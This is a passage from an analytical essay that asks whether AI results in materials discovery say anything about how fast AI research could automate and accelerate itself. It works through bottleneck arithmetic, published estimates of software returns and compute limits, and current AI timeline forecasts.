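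The reported figures were also slow to be corrected. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (June 2025) credits GNoME with over 2.2 million "new stable inorganic materials" and the A-Lab with 41 successes out of 58, more than a year after the main critiques appeared. By November 2026, Xu and colleagues were using the corrected figure of 36 out of 57. The correction took more than two years, which is too slow for an early-warning signal.

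### Early warning, late confirmation or no guide

80,000 Hours comes closest to treating materials discovery as an early warning when it lists AI-predicted crystals among its reasons to expect powerful AI soon. In *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), Kedar Hippalgaonkar sees "early signs" that materials science is approaching its equivalent of AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that made predicting protein structures routine, though he warns that disorder and synthesis remain obstacles. The best argument for the early-warning view is the order in which the steps were automated. Software first proposed compounds, then robots ran the experiments, and judging the results came last. AI research may well follow the same order, and its agents already write and run code better than they decide which results to trust. But the materials cases don't indicate when AI research would reach each step.

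GNoME and MatterGen are no guide to the pace of AI research. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue that the methods that transformed language and images do not carry over to materials, because data are scarce and synthesis is complicated. They want AI combined with deep chemical knowledge. Their argument is about materials, but if it is right that the field is hard for reasons of its own, slow progress there need not mean slow progress in AI research, where data are plentiful and nothing has to be synthesized. The models' rankings on Material Discovery Bench match their programming rankings only weakly, which is slight evidence for the same view.

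*Late confirmation.* On this view, AI first automates work that can be checked quickly and reliably, such as mathematics and programming, and automates physical science only later. Liam Fedus of Periodic Labs gives this explanation for why mathematics and code are ahead. The view fits the agents best, since the same models that help to double the pace of AI development wrote only one plausible recipe among 500. Even so, materials science has some value as evidence, because it involves a great deal of work that only an expert can judge, and METR's estimate covers little work of that kind. If a laboratory run by agents made a series of previously unreported compounds, and outside chemists confirmed most of them, that would be good evidence that AI had learned to make such judgments. By then, however, AI research might already have been accelerating for years.

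## What the materials evidence changes in forecasts

The materials results are a poor guide to when AI research will speed up. They say more about how much of research AI can speed up, and how far the remainder holds back the whole. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose AI does a share f of the research work s times faster, with s equal to 100. In materials science, suppose f is 0.4, covering reading, proposing, calculating and planning, while making, identifying and measuring samples take as long as before. The work then takes 0.6 + 0.004 = 0.604 of the old time, which makes it 1.66 times as fast. In AI research, suppose f is 0.8. The work then takes 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 of the old time, which makes it 4.8 times as fast. Both values of f are assumptions, and nobody has measured either. Infinitely fast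 AI would raise these speedups only to 1.67 and 5, so once the tools are fast, the overall speedup depends almost entirely on f.

The formula also assumes that the parts of the work come in fixed proportions, so extra thinking can't replace an experiment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that it partly can. It treats research effort as C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical work and equipment, because labour accounts for about 70% of US research spending. A hundred times as much thinking would then produce 100^0.7, or about 25 times, as much research. The bottleneck formula with f = 0.7 gives about 3.3 times.

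The A-Lab's record slightly supports the more generous view. For one target, its software used recorded reactions to cut 72 possible experiments to 48, so reasoning replaced some furnace time. But a reduction of a third is far smaller than a factor of 25, and the 70% figure includes the wages of people who weigh powders and repair instruments, whom better AI would not replace.

### When software progress feeds on itself

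The bottleneck formula gives a single gain. Forecasts of self-accelerating progress also have to say what happens when each gain speeds up the search for the next. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a fixed set of chips can do, and let R be the research input. Economists of growth use a model in which

growth rate of S ∝ R^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as S rises.

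If AI does all the research on fixed chips, doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so it increases with S when r = λ/β exceeds 1.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of S raises the growth rate by 7%. If the first doubling takes a month, S doubles about 23 times in a year and becomes infinite in the model after about 15 months, though in practice some physical limit would stop it. With β = 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 10%. S then doubles about eight times in the year, a 256-fold gain, and its growth keeps slowing. Progress can therefore be very fast for a while even when r is below 1.

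In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) make the same point with a model that leaves out duplication. If the first doubling takes one month and r = 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. With r = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

All of this assumes that R keeps pace with S. If people still do a fixed share of the work, and nothing can substitute for that share, R can't rise above 1/(1 − f) times its old level however large S becomes. With R capped, β slows growth whatever the value of λ. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires f to keep rising as well as an r above 1.

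### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing how fast software efficiency has grown by how fast research input has grown. An r of 1 means that efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Besides Eth and Davidson's, the main estimates come from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), and Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

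| Estimate | r | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | About 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with fixed hardware | Several kinds of software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 (1.1 to 3.2) | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 (0.7 to 2.1) | Computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | Four measures of efficiency, pooled |

Most of the central values for r are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. Tadepalli's figure shows why the uncertainty is so large. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, so r is just above 1. But the four measures of efficiency differ by more than a factor of ten. One is the cost of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. It fell 3.2-fold a year after allowing for better hardware, and on that measure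 alone r would be about 1.4.

Another measure counts only improvements that would have helped at any scale of training. Between 2012 and 2023, the algorithms in that analysis became 6,930 times as efficient, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depended on scale. That leaves a gain of about 2.6-fold in 11 years, or 9% a year, which would put r at about 0.1. This measure is especially relevant because the model describes progress on a fixed stock of chips, where nobody can move to a larger scale.

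Tadepalli also addresses the requirement that f keep rising. The paper defines a second return, which measures how quickly AI takes over tasks that only people can currently do, and an acceleration requires both returns to exceed 1. The central estimate of the second return is 3.45. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since the inputs are rough and the model leaves out the chips researchers use for experiments.

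Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They take r to be 1 and measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By their calculation, the loop sustains itself only if each additional point on the index makes research 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9%. They get it by spreading a fourfold productivity gain, reported by Anthropic's staff in a survey, over the 16 points that models gained from February 2025 (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). They think fourfold is very probably too high.

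This is compatible with METR's finding, two months later, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's staff and chips were also growing during that time, but an acceleration is self-sustaining only if it continues when they stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is getting stronger, so a 9% average over more than a year may understate its current size.

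### Whether chips for experiments limit progress

If AI supplied unlimited researchers, they would still need chips to test their ideas. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to chips, firms use σ% more chips per worker. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can largely make up for scarce chips, but if σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output.

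Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their simpler model, research uses labour and raw computing power, and σ is 2.58. In the other, research uses labour and experiments close to the size of the largest models, which get more expensive as the models grow, and σ is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero means that more labour would add nothing without more large experiments.

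The two answers lead to opposite forecasts. The last column below uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, as above. For the middle row, it weights labour at 0.55 and chips at 0.45, as in Tadepalli's earlier model of Anthropic's progress.

| How labour and chips combine | Condition for acceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labour can replace chips (σ above 1) | λ/β above 1 | 1.2, so progress accelerates |
| In between (σ = 1) | 0.55 × λ/β above 1 | 0.66, so progress slows |
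| Labour can't replace chips (σ below 1) | β below 0, meaning ideas get easier to find | Progress slows |

The data are too weak to choose between these cases. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments per company in advance, and the second model depends on this number. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of the assumed one to three. A constant error in the ratio would not change σ, but a gap this wide suggests that nobody outside the companies knows how the ratio has changed.

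Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think researchers could work around a shortage of chips. More efficient software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Abundant AI researchers could also find bugs before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early, and concentrate on improvements that need little computing, such as better prompting. However, as the largest models grow, an experiment of a given size may be less informative about them. Eth and Davidson cut their estimate of r roughly in half to allow for fixed hardware.

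Some forecasts treat the length of training runs as a delay more than a barrier. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, all the runs together take less than 20 months, however many there are. If each takes 75% as long, the limit is eight months. Furnace time is much harder to shorten. Each sample in the Berkeley glovebox needed 21 hours of heating, which better agents could not reduce. Slow experiments in materials science are therefore not a reason to lower estimates of how quickly AI companies could shorten their own experiments.

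The newest evidence favours some substitution between labour and large experiments. If the two were perfect complements, AI help for researchers could not have sped up Anthropic's progress unless experiments had grown too. Davidson and Tadepalli disagree about whether they grew.

### The share of work that resists automation

Tadepalli's estimate that AI takes over tasks fast enough rests on METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than the horizon and none that is longer. Using the lengths of 96 METR tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

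The materials cases are a reason to doubt that tasks are hard because they are long. A crystallographer needs at most a few hours to notice that a known compound explains a diffraction pattern, or that two metals in a formula would mix. The A-Lab's and MatterGen's software missed such things because nobody had given it a reliable test for them. General models may do better. In the ElementsClaw project, GPT-5 found 154 of 158 known superconductors in the literature, a task that also takes some judgment. But the general models that searched for chip insulators wrote almost no usable recipes.

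With Tadepalli's other central values unchanged, the return from taking over tasks falls from 3.45 to 1 only if each doubling of the horizon automates about 23% of the remaining work instead of 60%. For that to happen, many short tasks would have to stay out of reach because nobody can score them. Materials research may well be like that, but AI research would have to resemble it much more than the speed-up at Anthropic suggests.

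A direct measurement of AI research would be better than an analogy with materials discovery. Tadepalli reports that Anthropic has divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. Anthropic has published only totals. The full list would show whether the work still left to people consists of long tasks or of tasks without a reliable test. It would also provide a measured figure to replace the 0.8 assumed above.

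### The cost of checking

The bottleneck formula leaves out the quality of what AI produces, which is where the materials cases are most useful. Suppose a researcher spends four hours developing an idea and one hour checking it, and half the ideas are right. Each confirmed result takes ten hours. Now suppose AI develops ideas 100 times faster. If half of them are still right, a confirmed result takes 2.1 hours, the same 4.8-fold gain as before. If only one in ten is right, it takes 10.4 hours, which is slower than working without AI.

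A forecaster who counts only how fast AI produces ideas, code or candidate crystals will overestimate the gain whenever people have to check the results. Material Discovery Bench is an extreme case, because someone who had to read 500 recipes to find one worth trying might prefer to write their own.

In AI research, programs do most of the checking, but checking takes more compute as the gains shrink. Telling a 0.5% improvement from noise took 64 small training runs in the earlier example. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs, so a 0.25% improvement takes 256. If AI researchers use up the large improvements quickly, they will need far more chips to confirm the ones that are left, which makes a chip shortage more likely to limit progress.

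Cunningham and colleagues expect a growth spurt in work that takes few resources to check, such as making models run faster, and less help with designing new architectures, which takes many more resources to check. Such a spurt can die out. Suppose a model's computation has two equal parts, and AI cuts one of them to a hundredth of its size. The total falls to 50.5% of what it was, and further work on the smaller part gains almost nothing. GNoME did something similar in materials discovery by greatly reducing the resources needed to propose stable crystals.

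They also separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. They suggest that a narrow acceleration could solve old mathematical problems and yield new materials from computational chemistry, while messier fields move slowly. But computational chemistry alone has mostly produced candidates, and turning them into materials belongs with the messier fields.

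### The slower loop through better chips

Materials research could also speed up AI directly by supplying better inputs. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three ways AI could improve the inputs to its own development: writing better software, designing better chips, and helping to build the factories that make chips. Software has the shortest delay, the time it takes to train a new model. Chip production has the longest, because it requires building factories. An intelligence explosion could come from software alone, from software and chip technology together, or from all three.

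New materials contribute mainly to the chip technology feedback loop. The search for heat-conducting insulators, on which Discovered Materials tested the frontier models, is an attempt to speed up that loop. The loop's returns to research look high. Eth and Davidson put r for computing hardware at about 7 historically, and at about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. An r of 5 means that the cost of computing halved five times for each doubling of total research spending. Eth and Davidson think these figures may be too high, because factories also cut costs through experience and scale.

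The loop from better materials to better AI can be slow even when the returns are high. If a new insulating layer let chips do twice as much computing, it might still take eight years to get from an experiment to a factory. The world's AI computing capacity currently doubles every seven months, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, mostly because companies buy more chips. In this example, eight years of materials work would add as much computing capacity as seven months of spending does now. Better materials would matter far more if spending stopped growing, since computing power could then keep rising only if chips improved.

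Even a major materials result in 2027 would hardly change a forecast for 2028. It could change one for 2040 or 2050, particularly for someone who thinks, as the Periodic Labs researcher Pandey does, that the supply of chips will soon limit software progress.

### Current forecasts and what would move them

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a large, deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Earlier in the year, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that one author had moved the median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point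 at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for coding.

The project's original model relied on METR's time horizons for coding, and the main evidence for its November update is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Neither the model nor the update is based on materials discovery.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for a broader milestone. Its panel defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If so, the median expert expected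 it in 2050, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, expected it in 2047. The published summary does not mention materials results.

The survey closed on 11 May 2026, before the year's largest mathematical results and METR's assessment of Anthropic. Experts expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. An older survey, in which METR (2025) and the institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about AI research acceleration, may also have been too cautious. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute (chips multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. METR later estimated nearly a doubling at Anthropic within 15 months, though on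 a different measure.

How much a materials result should change any of these forecasts depends on how much likelier the result is if the forecast is right than if it is wrong. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028. Another list of computed crystals might have a 95% chance of appearing if AI does so and a 90% chance if it doesn't, so its appearance would raise the estimate to 51%. If outside chemists instead confirmed 20 previously unreported compounds from a laboratory run by agents, and the chance of that was 40% if the forecast is right and 20% if it is wrong, the estimate would rise to 67%. These probabilities are invented, but the second kind of result is stronger evidence than the first.

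To affect the AI Futures Project's forecast, a materials result would have to be evidence about work that only an expert can judge, which METR's measurement mostly missed. A good test would give agents and experienced chemists the same laboratory, goal and number of samples, and have outsiders assess each group's findings without knowing whose they were. Neither the Berkeley nor the Tokyo experiment included such a comparison. If the agents chose and interpreted experiments as well as the chemists did, that would support the idea that agents could also replace the best AI researchers, whose work includes deciding which ideas to trust at full scale. A failure would be weaker evidence, because models are trained on far more code than furnace records.

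The institute's milestone depends on materials research more directly. Its definition covers every non-physical occupation, and deciding what a diffraction pattern shows is part of such an occupation, or close to one, though loading crucibles is not. A blind test of crystallographers against current models on the disputed A-Lab and MatterGen patterns would be cheap to run. If the models won, that would remove only one obstacle among many, so it should bring the forecast date forward only slightly. If models still lost to crystallographers in the 2030s, after years of training on such patterns, that alone would prevent the milestone from being met.
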